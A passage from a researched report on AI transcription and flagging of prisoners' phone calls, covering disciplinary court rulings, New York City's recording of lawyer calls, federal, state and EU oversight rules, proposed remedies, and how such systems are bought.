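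Two reasons for such a low bar are that a prison sometimes has to act quickly and that prisoners who testify against others may be in danger. These reasons carry less weight when the evidence is a recording, because it already exists and doesn't depend on a witness who could be intimidated. Playing it could still reveal an investigation into someone else.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana decided *Smith v. Warden* on May 4, 2026. Daniel Smith, a prisoner, had lost 160 days of credit because an investigator believed he was arranging to smuggle Suboxone in through Turkey Run State Park, where prisoners worked. On one call, Smith told someone to add "Run" to a text message, and the other person replied that it was a state park. On another, according to the conduct report, he said "Nate is supposed to replace those 15."

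Smith argued that three of the six calls played at his hearing weren't from his account. He also told the hearing officer that he couldn't hear the number 15 in the recording. The judge upheld the finding, ruling that the conduct report, including the investigator's interpretation of the calls based on his training and experience, was some evidence of guilt. The report also stated that staff had identified Smith from his bed location and from video of the phones. The judge quoted Smith's objection about the number 15 but didn't decide whether he was right, because the some-evidence standard didn't require it.

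The investigator may well have understood the calls correctly, but the case shows how little a prisoner can achieve in federal court by disputing the words of a call. In *Smith v. Pretorius* (2025), before the same court, Smith challenged a separate finding made on the same day as the first. The same investigator had reported that references to package stamps, Powerball tickets and "the thinner the better" were code for Suboxone. Smith had asked to hear the calls in advance, but staff played them only at the hearing. The judge held that the Constitution gave Smith a chance to present evidence at the hearing, but not to review the evidence beforehand.

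Courts can uphold prison discipline without a recording. Accurso's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Use Of "Some Evidence" Standard* describes a 2021 ruling in which a federal appeals court upheld the loss of 68 days' credit based on guards' incident reports. The prisoner had pointed to surveillance video that he said contradicted one of the reports.

### Stricter courts in Kentucky and New York

State courts sometimes require more. Sammy Mobley, a Kentucky prisoner, made six calls to his wife in 2013 and 2014, and two guards accused him of using coded language to have contraband delivered to the prison farm. Mobley said he was talking about his own farm and produced photographs of it. He asked the hearing officer to listen to the full recordings for context, but the officer refused. In 2016 the Kentucky Court of Appeals ruled that the officer should have agreed, according to Prison Legal News' *Kentucky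 Prisoners Entitled to Review of Audio Recordings at Disciplinary Hearing*. The state's supreme court had already recognised such a right for video, and the appeals judges saw only a "negligible difference" between video and audio.

New York courts require "substantial evidence", a higher standard than "some evidence". In *Grimmett v. Riley* (1993), the Appellate Division annulled a finding against a prisoner. An investigator said he had identified the speaker on recorded calls using confidential information, visiting records, the phone's location and voice identification. But the record contained no evidence that anyone had identified the prisoner's voice, and the confidential information consisted only of the conclusion that the prisoner had taken part.

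Mistakes about what was said have also led courts there to annul findings. In the same court's *Matter of Brooks v Commissioner of Special Hous. Unit* (2012), an officer testified that a prisoner's wife had mentioned buying "3½ ounces" and that the prisoner had used the Spanish word for heroin. The certified transcript contained neither remark, and the court annulled the finding.

*Matter of McGriff v Venettozzi* (2017), from the same court, shows that the stricter standard can also protect someone who may be guilty. Another prisoner's wife had handed over heroin when she arrived for a visit, and an investigator believed that Dewitt McGriff had arranged the delivery in code. But the recorded conversation had many inaudible stretches, and the investigator never identified the code words. The judges annulled the smuggling finding but upheld one for making third-party calls.

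### A machine flag in place of a listener

The phone-call cases above were decided mainly on what people said they had heard in a recording or read in a transcript. None settles how a court would treat a flag from software, so what follows is inferred from the rulings. The court's treatment would depend largely on how the flag entered the record.

In most cases, the record probably wouldn't show that software had flagged the call. An investigator would listen to the call and report what he heard, so the record would look just like Smith's. If the machine transcript had led him to hear the wrong word, the judge would see only a trained officer's opinion.

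An investigator might instead quote the machine transcript in his report. A federal court would probably uphold the finding even if the prisoner disputed a word, as happened when Smith disputed the number 15. In Kentucky, the prisoner could ask the hearing officer to play the call. In New York, a certified transcript without the incriminating word could defeat the charge, as it did in Brooks's case.

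The hardest case is a finding that rests on a score alone, such as one of the voice matches in Fort Bend. A judge could accept it, because the test under *Hill* is only whether any evidence could support the finding, regardless of how often evidence of that kind is wrong. In the million-call example, a flag makes it about 90 times more likely that a call is concerning, raising the probability from 0.01 percent to about 0.9 percent. The flag is evidence in that sense, but the call is still almost certainly harmless.

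A better argument for rejecting a bare score, one with no measured error rate, is that it comes with no explanation. In *Borda v. Losiewicz et al* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland accepted an officer's claim to be "100%" certain of a voice. But the officer had explained that he had listened to about 500 of the man's calls, and the hearing officer also had a description of surveillance video that supported the same conclusion. A bare score is closer to the confidential information in Grimmett's case, which gave a conclusion without the facts behind it.

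### Barriers to a challenge

A prisoner can't challenge software he doesn't know about. The notice he receives must name the rule and summarise the facts behind the charge, but nothing in the Indiana rulings suggests that it must explain how the investigator found the call. Parrish told Kozlowski that prisoners in Carter County rightly believed the jail lacked the staff to listen to every call, but didn't know that Securus was listening on the jail's behalf, and he said, "What the inmates don't know—that's fine."

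Someone who did find out would still struggle to show that the software is unreliable. In Smith's 2026 case, the judge cited an earlier ruling that prison administrators don't have to produce evidence they don't have. An agency that has never measured its false positive rate therefore has nothing to hand over, and it has a perverse incentive not to measure it, because prisoners could use the result as evidence.

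Vendors treat their formulas as trade secrets, and Securus advertises more than 70 proprietary technologies. Secrecy may justify withholding a formula, but it is a poor reason to withhold an error rate, which reveals almost nothing about how the software works. A prisoner could also use the score for his own call, the matched keyword and the machine transcript to contest a flag without learning the formula.

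To win a claim that staff withheld evidence, federal courts also require a prisoner to show that the evidence was favourable to him and could have changed the result. That is hard to show about a system log he has never seen. Smith had at least heard the recordings by the time he went to court.

He also usually has to make these arguments without a lawyer. Jose Borda, the prisoner in the Maryland case, was accused of letting his cousin use his phone account. He chose the prison's education supervisor as his staff representative and asked her to watch the surveillance video, which he believed would clear him. She told the hearing officer that it showed his cousin on the phone. She may have been right, but her account became part of the case against Borda. He said the hearing officer had refused to watch the video himself.

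Borda's main penalty was 120 days of phone restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland held that a temporary loss of phone privileges isn't a serious enough hardship to trigger the *Wolff* protections. A prisoner who temporarily loses phone privileges, the penalty most closely tied to call monitoring, may therefore have only the prison's own rules to rely on.

The threat of losing calls may discourage challenges, since a prisoner who disputes a flag draws attention to his conversations and may fear a longer restriction. No study appears to have measured how often this happens. Going to court is also slow. Smith's 2026 ruling came nearly 27 months after his hearing, about five times the 160 days at stake. In the 2021 case that Accurso describes, the court warned the prisoner that he risked a financial penalty if he kept repeating arguments it considered frivolous.

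### Criminal trials

Defendants in criminal cases have much stronger rights. They have a lawyer who can cross-examine the investigator, and the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the defence, and statutes and court rules can require more. For example, if a voice search had ranked two other prisoners above the defendant, his lawyer would have a good argument for seeing the results.

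These protections helped Bain before his retrial in 2009. Experts examined the disputed four seconds, and after extensive legal argument at the highest levels, the court kept that passage from the jury, which acquitted him. Fraser and Kinoshita also warn that lawyers and judges are probably no better than their students at resisting a misleading transcript, so a defence lawyer who listens while reading the police transcript may agree to words that nobody said.

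The right to disclosure is of little use if neither lawyer knows that software was involved. Many cases end in a plea bargain before anyone tests the evidence in court. Kozlowski describes a man in Carter County who was jailed for attempting to kill his wife and forbidden to contact her. He was due to receive a three-year plea deal on a Monday. On the Friday before, an investigator heard that he might have phoned her. Securus's analysts searched 300 to 400 minutes of calls and found the conversation, and the deal rose to between six and eight years. There is no sign that the analysts were wrong, but a mistaken identification could lengthen a plea deal just as quickly.

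### Relatives outside

The people prisoners call have even fewer ways to contest a flag. They face no disciplinary charge, so they get no notice, hearing or statement of the evidence. Investigators may still look them up. A LeoTech employee told Thomson Reuters about using its CLEAR database "extensively" to find information about phone subscribers.

If a reviewer mistakes a mother's remark about a "window" for a reference to methamphetamine, her name and phone number may be included in an intelligence report. In Suffolk County, such reports went to other police forces and to immigration agencies. She could request the records under a public records law, but she would have to know which agency to ask, and agencies often withhold investigative files. Even if the original report were corrected, the copies sent to other agencies might not be.

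Relatives can also lose visits. When the New York court cleared Brooks of conspiring with his wife, it ordered the prison to expunge the charges and restore any good time he had lost. It declined to restore his visits because the prison had revoked them separately from the disciplinary decision, so he would need to bring another case.

### Why there are no well-known victims

Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski, who obtained internal emails from several agencies, do not name anyone a prison punished because of a mistaken AI flag. Neither does Francescani, who interviewed officials in several states. None of the court cases described above turned on a software flag. Supporters of monitoring could reasonably ask why these sources identify no victims after years of use and billions of minutes of calls.

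A wrongful punishment becomes public only if several unlikely things happen. The prisoner has to learn that software flagged him, pursue the case beyond the prison, get proof that the flag was wrong, and either come to a reporter's attention or have a court describe the error in a ruling. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if the chances of these steps were 5, 20, 20 and 50 percent, each given the ones before, one in every 1,000 wrongful punishments would become public.

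At that rate, if there had been 100 wrongful punishments, the chance that none would be publicly known is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. If there had been none, the chance would be 100 percent. The absence of publicly known cases is therefore very weak evidence that no wrongful punishments have occurred.

The absence of public cases would be stronger evidence against a very large number of wrongful punishments. If there had been 5,000, the chance that none became public would be below 1 percent on the same assumptions. But the percentages in those assumptions are invented, and if prisoners almost never learn that software flagged them, even thousands of mistakes could stay hidden. An agency could get far better evidence by recording which disciplinary cases began with a flag and having someone who hasn't seen the transcripts listen to a random sample of the calls behind those cases.

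## Outside oversight and the rules that apply

People outside the vendors and jails have uncovered several failures in call monitoring, each of which had left evidence that outsiders could see.

| Failure | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade's jail phones cut off innocent calls | A customer, then the state regulator | Phone bills, test calls and company records |
| New York City's jail phones recorded calls to lawyers | Defence lawyers | Recordings in prosecutors' files |
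| Jails in Alabama and Suffolk County used Verus on calls about their own reputations | Reporters | Public records requests |

A harmless call that software wrongly flags leaves no trace of this kind.

### New York City's recorded calls to lawyers

Securus ran a phone system in New York City's jails that recorded every call unless the number dialled was on a *do-not-record list*. The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI Issues Review of an Investigation by City Department of Correction* (2023) describes how the list worked and how it failed.

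A lawyer who wanted calls exempt from recording wrote to the Department of Correction, which runs the jails, and gave a state registration number and a phone number. The department checked the request. It could enter a few numbers into the system itself, but it sent longer lists to Securus. The system was supposed to log the time and length of each call to a listed number and keep no audio.

The list only blocks recording of calls to the phone numbers on it. If a lawyer switches to a new mobile phone, or a prisoner's mother adds the lawyer to a three-way call, the system records what they say. Each listed number also had a setting that blocked recording either from every city jail or from a single building. Securus set numbers belonging to the Bronx Defenders, a public defender office, to block recording only from the Bronx criminal courthouse, so the system recorded calls to those numbers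 from everywhere else.

Securus first said it had misunderstood the city's request. A corrections official later told the City Council that one Securus employee had chosen the wrong setting. Numbers added early in the pandemic, when lawyers began working from home on their own phones, were the worst affected.

Defence lawyers learned of the error through *discovery*, the process in which prosecutors share evidence with the defence before trial. On December 8, 2020, the Bronx Defenders told the city that Bronx prosecutors had sent them recordings of the defenders' own calls with clients. Securus checked only that office's numbers. Two months later Brooklyn Defender Services reported the same problem, and Securus widened its audit to other offices and to the 12 months from March 2020.

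| Office | Phone numbers | Recorded calls |
|---|---|---|
| Brooklyn Defender Services | 105 | 1,547 |
| Legal Aid Society | 158 | 1,302 |
| Neighborhood Defender Service of Harlem | 20 | 630 |
| New York County Defender Services | 27 | 347 |
| Bronx Defenders | 12 | 102 |
| Total | 322 | 3,928 |

The Legal Aid Society had warned the city in May 2020 that the system was recording calls to its lawyers. The Department of Correction had mistaken one of the society's lists for a duplicate and never sent it to Securus. When Securus added that list to its audit, the number of recorded calls to the society rose from 173 to 1,302. More than a quarter of all the recorded calls therefore seem to result from the city's mistake rather than the wrong setting.

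### What the city's investigators concluded

In March 2021, the mayor asked the New York City Department of Investigation to look into the recordings. Two years later, the department reported that the errors were significant but apparently unintentional, and affected "a very small percentage of privileged communications".

The evidence doesn't support that last finding. The investigators compared the 322 affected numbers with the more than 270,000 on the list, which gives 0.12 percent. But many of the listed numbers may belong to lawyers who had no client in jail. A better measure would be the share of calls to lawyers that the system recorded, but the investigators didn't give the total number of calls to lawyers. If only 5,000 of the listed numbers had received any calls, the error would have affected more than 6 percent of the numbers in use.

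The inquiry was also not fully independent. The investigators analysed audits by Securus and the Department of Correction instead of searching the recordings. They use the phone system for their own cases, and some may have downloaded privileged calls.

By then, Securus and the city had switched every listed number to the setting that covers all jails, and Securus had set up a website where anyone can check whether a number is private. They had also changed the warning at the start of recorded calls, which now says plainly that the call isn't private and tells people who think it should be to hang up and register the number.

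They also introduced spot checks. A second Securus employee checks 20 percent of the numbers in each new batch, and the Department of Correction checks one request in ten each month. These checks would catch a wrong setting applied to a whole batch. But if the two checks are independent, both would miss a single wrong number about 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

The city later added the numbers of all lawyers registered in the state, and Securus skipped the 20 percent check because the list was too large. A random sample of 3,000 numbers would have been enough. If Securus had found no mistakes in it, the error rate was probably below one in 1,000, by the rule of three.

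The investigators made four recommendations to the Department of Correction:

- Train staff every year to recognise a privileged call, and require them in writing to report one to the department's lawyers at once.
- Put the new protections into a written directive.
- Warn lawyers not to accept conference or three-way calls from clients, because the system will record them.
- Tell the Department of Investigation immediately about any improper recording, which the Department of Correction had failed to do.

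None of these requires regular outside testing. One test call to the Bronx Defenders from any jail, followed by a search for the recording, would have exposed the wrong setting. Discovery revealed it only because prosecutors had obtained the recordings and shared them.

In an undated statement, Securus Technologies called the mistake a "clerical error" that affected less than 0.1 percent of listed numbers, slightly below the figure from the city's counts. Based on public information about the phone numbers, it said only about half of the accessed recordings were of calls to lawyers, and the rest were of calls to people such as social workers. A social worker at a defender office may be working on the client's case, so some of those calls could have been privileged too.

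Securus also argued that everyone on the calls had heard the recording warning and consented by staying on the line. This defence is weak because the lawyers had registered their numbers so that the city wouldn't record them, and a client in jail may have no other quick way to reach a lawyer. But the warning could have alerted them that a number wasn't being treated as protected, because the system doesn't play it on calls to protected numbers.

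The New York investigators cite similar lawsuits over recorded calls with lawyers in California, Kansas and Texas. Securus has settled some of the suits against it and denies recording protected calls on purpose, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Its main competitor, GTL (now ViaPath), acknowledged that many protected calls were recorded in Orange County, California. The investigators concluded that a different company might do no better.

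None of this required AI, and the New York inquiry mentions no automated transcription. But if a jail also transcribes its calls, the same mistake would put a lawyer's advice into a searchable archive. The jail would then have to delete the transcript and any summary or alert, as well as the audio.

### Congress, rights groups and reporters

In its report on the Justice Department's budget, the House Appropriations Committee (2021) told the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, to study AI monitoring of prisoners' calls and report on whether it was feasible and appropriate for purposes including crime and suicide prevention. The committee also asked the institute to identify gaps in the intelligence that agencies were getting. It didn't ask for error rates, and it set no deadline, although it set deadlines for several other studies.

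Bill Partridge, an Alabama police chief, said federal use of Verus would "prevent a lot of inmate deaths", according to Inquirer Technology's *US prisons mull AI to analyze inmate phone calls*. Scott Kernan of LEO said the company doesn't target any race or gender because it listens to all communications, but listening to everyone doesn't rule out unequal error rates. The linguists Bender and Tatman wrote an article opposing the idea.

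U.S. Congress (2022) dropped one of the committee's other research requests from the final spending agreement and revised another, but left this one unchanged. No public study appears to answer it. The National Institute of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence in Corrections* (2020), an eight-page overview, came out a year before the request. The institute may have reported to the committee privately. The Justice Department's own prison system bought Verus in May 2026 without a public answer to Congress's question.

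In February 2022, more than 50 rights groups backed letters to the U.S. Attorney General, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, and New York's attorney general and inspector general, calling for an investigation. EPIC (2022), a privacy group that signed, said New York's prisons and jails had used AI to illegally record and transcribe lawyers' calls. New York City's inquiry later confirmed the recording but not the use of AI.

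Officials gave polite, vague replies, according to the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *U.S. prisoner surveillance tech faces crackdown calls* (2022). The Justice Department said it was reviewing technology programmes that received federal money, and the state inspector general's office promised to review the letter. Neither appears to have published findings about Verus since.

The letters followed the records requests by Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski. Such requests remain the most productive form of outside scrutiny. Documents from eight states show what officials searched for and who received the results. They also show why an agency's own checks aren't enough. Kevin Catalina, Suffolk County's undersheriff, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that his office reviewed its search terms every month and had never found a problem. But Suffolk's records included the report on a prisoner who had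 discussed telling the media about a COVID-19 outbreak. Either the monthly review missed that case or officials saw nothing wrong with it.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

The main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets extra duties for agencies that use *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register, an agency must test the system, assess its effects on people's rights, have it independently reviewed, monitor it, and offer an appeal to anyone the agency decides against.

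Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. Around the deadline, several changed their public lists of AI uses, and some removed the high-impact label from certain systems, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. An agency can legitimately remove the label if the system never met the definition, but the requirements then no longer apply to that system.

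Federal agencies have published little about their compliance. They reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact, but AI Analytics found an appeal process listed for only 16 of those. For each of the required safeguards, about 70 percent of agencies gave no information. Agencies describe their own systems, so they may have left out work they did or listed work they did poorly.

The Justice Department, which includes the Bureau of Prisons, listed 315 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 114 as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. A year earlier, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) showed 240 uses for the department, 124 of them in the categories that then carried extra duties. The share in such categories fell from 52 to 36 percent, but their definition had changed, so the drop doesn't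 show that the department's AI became less risky.

Hansen, a reporter at MeriTalk, wrote before the deadline that the FBI hadn't completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. Other parts of the Justice Department with such systems said their work was also unfinished. The department doesn't appear to have published a progress update since the deadline.

A FedScoop article describes several prison uses of AI in the department's 2025 inventory, including a program that predicts misconduct by new prisoners and others that estimate the risk of reoffending. The article doesn't mention call monitoring, but it doesn't cover all 315 entries and the department withheld some information, so this isn't conclusive.

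The timing may explain why Verus is absent from the 2025 inventory. The Bureau of Prisons posted its request for information about call analysis on December 3, 2025, and closed it on December 15, according to SamSearch. Agencies had to publish their 2025 inventories by January 28, 2026, before LEO's contract came in May. Verus should first appear in the 2026 inventory. No public assessment of the bureau's system appears to exist.

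The bureau can't leave Verus out of its AI reporting just because it is a commercial product. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report some off-the-shelf software collectively but required them to list every high-impact use individually.

The bureau could argue instead that Verus isn't high-impact because a person reviews each flag, so the software is never the principal basis for a punishment. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this wording could be a loophole. She said it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision at all. In call monitoring, for example, an investigator may decide on the punishment, but the flag may be the only reason anyone listened to the call.

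If the bureau classifies Verus as high-impact, the required testing could produce the first measured error rate for federal prison calls, though the public might still not see it. M-25-21 wouldn't have exposed the failures in Miami, New York City or Suffolk County, because it covers federal agencies and those jails are local.

Military prisons are another gap, because the public inventory excludes the Defense Department. The inventory won't list the system planned for Fort Leavenworth, which is supposed to produce reports "with evidentiary or operational value", according to DefenseScoop.

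### State, court and European rules

State laws on biometrics often exempt the police and their contractors. Illinois has one of the strictest, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint. It doesn't apply to government agencies or their contractors, so a prison phone company that takes voiceprints for an Illinois jail would probably be exempt. The law wouldn't have revealed Fort Bend's voiceprints even if the county had been in Illinois.

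Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when they use AI to write an official report. This could help a defendant if a language model wrote the police report. It probably wouldn't help someone if an AI system flagged their call but an officer then listened to it and wrote the report himself.

A bill in Congress, the Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act, would set up a 15-member task force on automatic transcription in state and federal courts. One of the task force's 15 questions would be whether the software alters what people with accents or dialects say. Apart from four federal members, nobody on the task force could work for or be paid by a company that sells AI. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on March 19, 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 7997* (2026).

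The bill covers court records, not prison calls, and it provides no funding and imposes no penalties. It wouldn't have exposed any of the failures described here. Its task force's findings on dialect could still be useful, because prison calls are much harder to transcribe than courtroom audio. The Justice Department's research institute, which Congress had asked to study prison calls, would run the task force.

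The European Union's AI Act applies to prisons in the EU because its definition of law enforcement includes carrying out criminal penalties. It bans software that predicts, based only on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. It classes other tools as high-risk, including software that profiles people during criminal investigations. Companies that make high-risk systems must test their accuracy and design them to keep logs. Public bodies must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them.

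Under the EU AI Act, a system that scores callers by their record and acquaintances would probably be high-risk, but a plain keyword search might not be. The Act's ban on certain AI uses has applied since February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act set a deadline of August 2030 for older systems that public authorities use.

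Under these duties, a regulator could learn of a high error rate before a prison used the system. The public would learn much less, because law enforcement agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. The Act doesn't cover an American jail that monitors calls within the United States.

### Public error reports

A law could require agencies to publish how many calls their software flags, what share of flags reviewers dismiss, and how the software performs on planted calls. These figures would reveal a high rate of false flags, which existing US rules are unlikely to do. Publication would have to be mandatory, because an agency that measured its errors voluntarily would give prisoners figures they could use against it.

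Publishing how often the software misses threats could help people evade it, but publishing its false flag rates would not. If a report showed that the software missed 60 percent of threats in one language, a gang could switch to that language. That is a good reason to give the sensitivity for each language only to an inspector. A gang learns nothing useful from hearing that reviewers dismiss 99 flags in 100, or that the system wrongly flags one group of callers twice as often as another.

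### Independent audits

An auditor could check for problems that never appear in an agency's own reports, such as calls the software missed or lawyers' phone numbers with the wrong monitoring setting. Agencies may object that an outsider would learn about live investigations and secret search terms. Security clearances and confidential annexes can address most of this concern, and employees of private vendors already see the same material.

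The New York inquiry shows that the choice of auditor matters a great deal. An auditor shouldn't use the recordings for its own investigations and should run its own tests instead of relying on the vendor's. To test the do-not-record list, the auditor could, with the lawyers' agreement, call a random sample of listed numbers from every jail and check whether the calls were recorded. This test would cost little and require no access to private conversations.

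### Disclosure to the accused

Defence lawyers discovered the New York recordings through disclosure. Prisons could extend disclosure to disciplinary cases by telling the prisoner that software flagged his call and giving him the matched words, the machine transcript and access to the audio.

Agencies could reasonably object that disclosure would teach prisoners which words to avoid and might expose an informant. An agency can limit the first risk by disclosing only what matched in the call it is using as evidence, not the whole search list. To address the second, a hearing officer could review the sensitive part privately. Private review would leave the prisoner with less to contest, so it should be an exception that the officer explains in writing.

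Disclosure wouldn't help relatives or anyone else who never faces a charge. It also reveals errors one at a time, so it can't show how common they are.

### Limits on purpose

A written rule could allow searches about suicide, violence and smuggling, and forbid searches for complaints about the jail or for conversations about a lawyer's advice. This rule would clearly have prohibited the Alabama search for praise of a jail's cleanliness. It could also limit how long agencies keep the results and whom they share them with. Beryl Lipton's main concern about these tools is how agencies store the data and feed it into other systems, according to The Marshall Project.

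The objection to a purpose limit is that a jail facing a new drug or a disease outbreak can't wait months for permission to search calls for it. A law could let officials add an urgent search immediately, provided that they record the reason and an outside body reviews it within a few weeks. The log of searches would be essential, because without it only the sheriff's office would enforce the limit, through the kind of monthly review that found nothing wrong in Suffolk County.

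### A ban

The groups that wrote in 2022 asked regulators to block further expansion of these tools. Bianca Tylek of Worth Rises told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that authorities rarely give up surveillance powers once they have them. This is a good reason to decide whether to allow the software before an agency reorganises its staff around it.

A ban is the only remedy that would end false flags from software altogether. It wouldn't have prevented the New York recordings, because the phone system would still have recorded the calls. It would also weaken security more than any other remedy, because staff would miss some threats that a keyword search would find. Catalina credited Verus with helping to prevent 86 suicides in Suffolk County. Nobody outside the programme appears to have checked that number, but even a small fraction of those lives would be a serious loss.

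The case for a complete ban therefore depends partly on error rates that nobody has published. The case for narrower bans is stronger. Legislatures could prohibit software marketed as detecting criminal intentions, since even careful reviewers may not agree on whether a caller has them. They could also prohibit voice searches for relatives whom nobody suspects of a crime, and bar agencies from punishing anyone because of a flag until an independent test has measured the system's false positive rate. While waiting for the results, an agency could still send a counsellor to a prisoner who talked about suicide, or search a cell for a weapon.

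## How monitoring systems are bought and paid for

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract. No federal rule requires a county jail to measure how often its software is wrong, but the county could refuse to buy the software until someone has measured this. Whether anyone asks about errors depends partly on how the county buys the software.

| Route | Who competes | When the public can find out | Who could require a test |
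|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a phone contract | Phone companies, mostly on the phone service | When a county board votes, if anyone mentions the AI | The county, at renewal |
| Federal grant | Agencies seeking money | When the funder announces the grant | The funder |
| Pre-approved purchasing list | Vendors, once, to get on the list | Possibly never, for a single purchase | The office that runs the list |
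| Direct contract | Anything from several bidders to one | Before or after signing | The agency |

### Phone contracts, grants and purchasing lists

Securus and ViaPath can include monitoring in a contract to run a jail's phones, so officials may think they are only choosing a phone company. In Texas, Fort Bend County (2025) gave Securus the exclusive right to install its applications in the jail's communications system and "derive revenue" from them. It also agreed not to give third parties access to the applications unless an agreement expressly allows it. An independent tester would presumably count as a third party, so accepting this clause without an exception for testers may rule out an outside audit.

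New York City is negotiating more openly. Its Department of Correction plans to pay Securus $23,235,000 over five years for voice and video calls, and the city posted the proposal for public comment in April 2026, according to StateScoop. The city has extended the old contract to the end of the year, so people worried about Securus's use of AI can still press for different terms.

An elected board can also remove a feature. Alachua County, Florida, had a 2019 contract that provided for covert voice enrolment. The county dropped voice identification from a later Securus contract, according to Alachua Chronicle's *Alachua County Commission approves new contract with Securus for jail phone calls*. One commissioner also wanted to require a warrant before anyone used AI to scan call data. A colleague asked what the sheriff's office thought, and the motion died for lack of a second.

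A grant lets an agency buy monitoring without using its own budget. Suffolk County received $700,000 in November 2020 as one of ten jurisdictions chosen by the Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, according to LEO Technologies' *Suffolk County Sheriff's Office Awarded $700K for Innovative Policing Strategies* (2020). LEO said the money was for "evidence-based solutions". By then the county had used Verus for a year and a half, and its main recorded evidence was a count of 96 reports. LEO's chief executive said he hoped to help other jurisdictions obtain funding.

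At LEO's list price of 8 cents a minute, $700,000 would pay for about 15 months of monitoring at Suffolk's peak of 600,000 minutes a month. When a grant runs out, the county has to pay for the system itself or give it up after staff have come to rely on it. Stephanie Krent of the Knight First Amendment Institute told Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski that such technology is "hard to let go" once an agency has it.

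Buying from pre-approved lists draws the least public attention. LEO has a contract with the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, and three with the state of Texas. Agencies can therefore buy its products without a new procurement or a public debate, as The Next Web pointed out. Securus sells through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing group led by state procurement chiefs and open to cities and counties, according to Securus Technologies' *NASPO ValuePoint Supplier Partner*. ViaPath is on the Hawaii State Procurement Office's *SPO Price List Contract No. 23-14* (2026), which draws on the same group's contracts.

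The terms on these lists can give buyers little protection. LEO Technologies' *Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) Contract* offers Verus at 5 cents a minute, with further discounts from 250 million minutes. For another $5,000 a year per user, an agency can look up the name, address history, associates and vehicles of the person a prisoner calls. LEO promises professional work and reasonable steps to keep out harmful code, but the published warranty doesn't mention the accuracy of transcripts or flags. LEO gives no refunds, although the full state contract may include other remedies.

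A vendor paid by the minute earns the same whether it transcribes a minute correctly or garbles it. The Texas terms do require LEO to produce certified monthly, quarterly and yearly reports on its notifications. If those reports count every flag, a Texas jail could use them to estimate its false positive rate.

LEO also advertises Verus on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online store for cloud software, where it calls the product "neutral and unbiased". Amazon adds that it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of vendors' descriptions.

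### Direct contracts and Cook County's refusal

Agencies can also contract with a vendor directly, sometimes in a hurry. Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski reported that in 2021, after Texas's governor declared a state of emergency over migration, the state hired LEO to work with facilities handling the rise in border crossings. Daniel Schwarz of the New York Civil Liberties Union saw this as another example of how the justification for monitoring changes over time.

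Documented refusals are rare, but Cook County, Illinois, rejected Verus because it was too expensive. The refusal shows that an agency may turn down monitoring when it has to pay from its own budget, but it is not evidence about how well Verus works.

A later dispute there shows the value of a public vote, because county commissioners heard an objection to a contract before they voted on it. According to longform.social, the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice and 80 other organisations asked the commissioners to delay a three-year contract with BriefCam, which sells video analysis software, until someone had reviewed conditions at the jail. Nine people had died there in a year. The sheriff's office replied that the jail produces more than 1.8 million hours of footage a month, far more than people can watch.

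### The federal contract

The Bureau of Prisons published its request for information on December 3, 2025, and gave companies 12 days to answer, twice as long as it had allowed for a similar inquiry, *Machine Language Translation* (2020). An agency uses a request for information to learn what companies sell before it decides what to require. A short deadline therefore does less harm than it would in a call for bids, though it still favours companies with an answer ready.

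The bureau titled its request "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Translation" and classed the service as translation and interpreting, according to a listing on Sweetspot, which tracks government contracts. It mentioned only in the description that it also wanted to detect crime and connect calls with other intelligence, so someone looking for new surveillance purchases could easily have missed the request.

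GSA issued a parallel request on the bureau's behalf. According to HigherGov's *DOJ*, a summary on a contract-tracking site, the system had to handle background noise, poor audio, slang and regional dialects. It also had to detect languages automatically, translate calls in or near real time, and take in electronic messages and scanned mail. Companies were to describe their earlier work in prisons and any risks they foresaw.

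Officials therefore knew about several of the main causes of transcription errors. Yet the public summaries of the two requests contain no maximum error rate, comparison between dialects or provision for an outside audit. They list "performance" as a topic but give no figure for it. The attachments to the requests may be more specific.

The solicitation, in which an agency tells bidders what they must deliver, would be more important, but no public solicitation for this contract appears to exist. This may be because the bureau bought through LEO's GSA contract. Agencies can ask companies on a GSA list for quotes without publishing a general call for bids. GSA's part in the market research makes this plausible, but neither the bureau nor LEO appears to have confirmed it.

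In May 2026, about five months after the deadline for replies, LEO announced an award of more than $106 million over five years. The Correctional News article doesn't mention rival bidders, a trial on federal calls or any accuracy requirement. The contract may include such terms, but it doesn't appear to be public.

The price is about $21.2 million a year, or roughly $177,000 for each of the bureau's 120 institutions. In a separate request for tablets, the bureau put the number of federal prisoners at about 150,000, which makes the cost about $141 per prisoner per year. The federal rate per minute is unknown, but at the Texas rate of 5 cents, the annual price would buy 424 million minutes of monitoring, or about 54 minutes a week for each prisoner.

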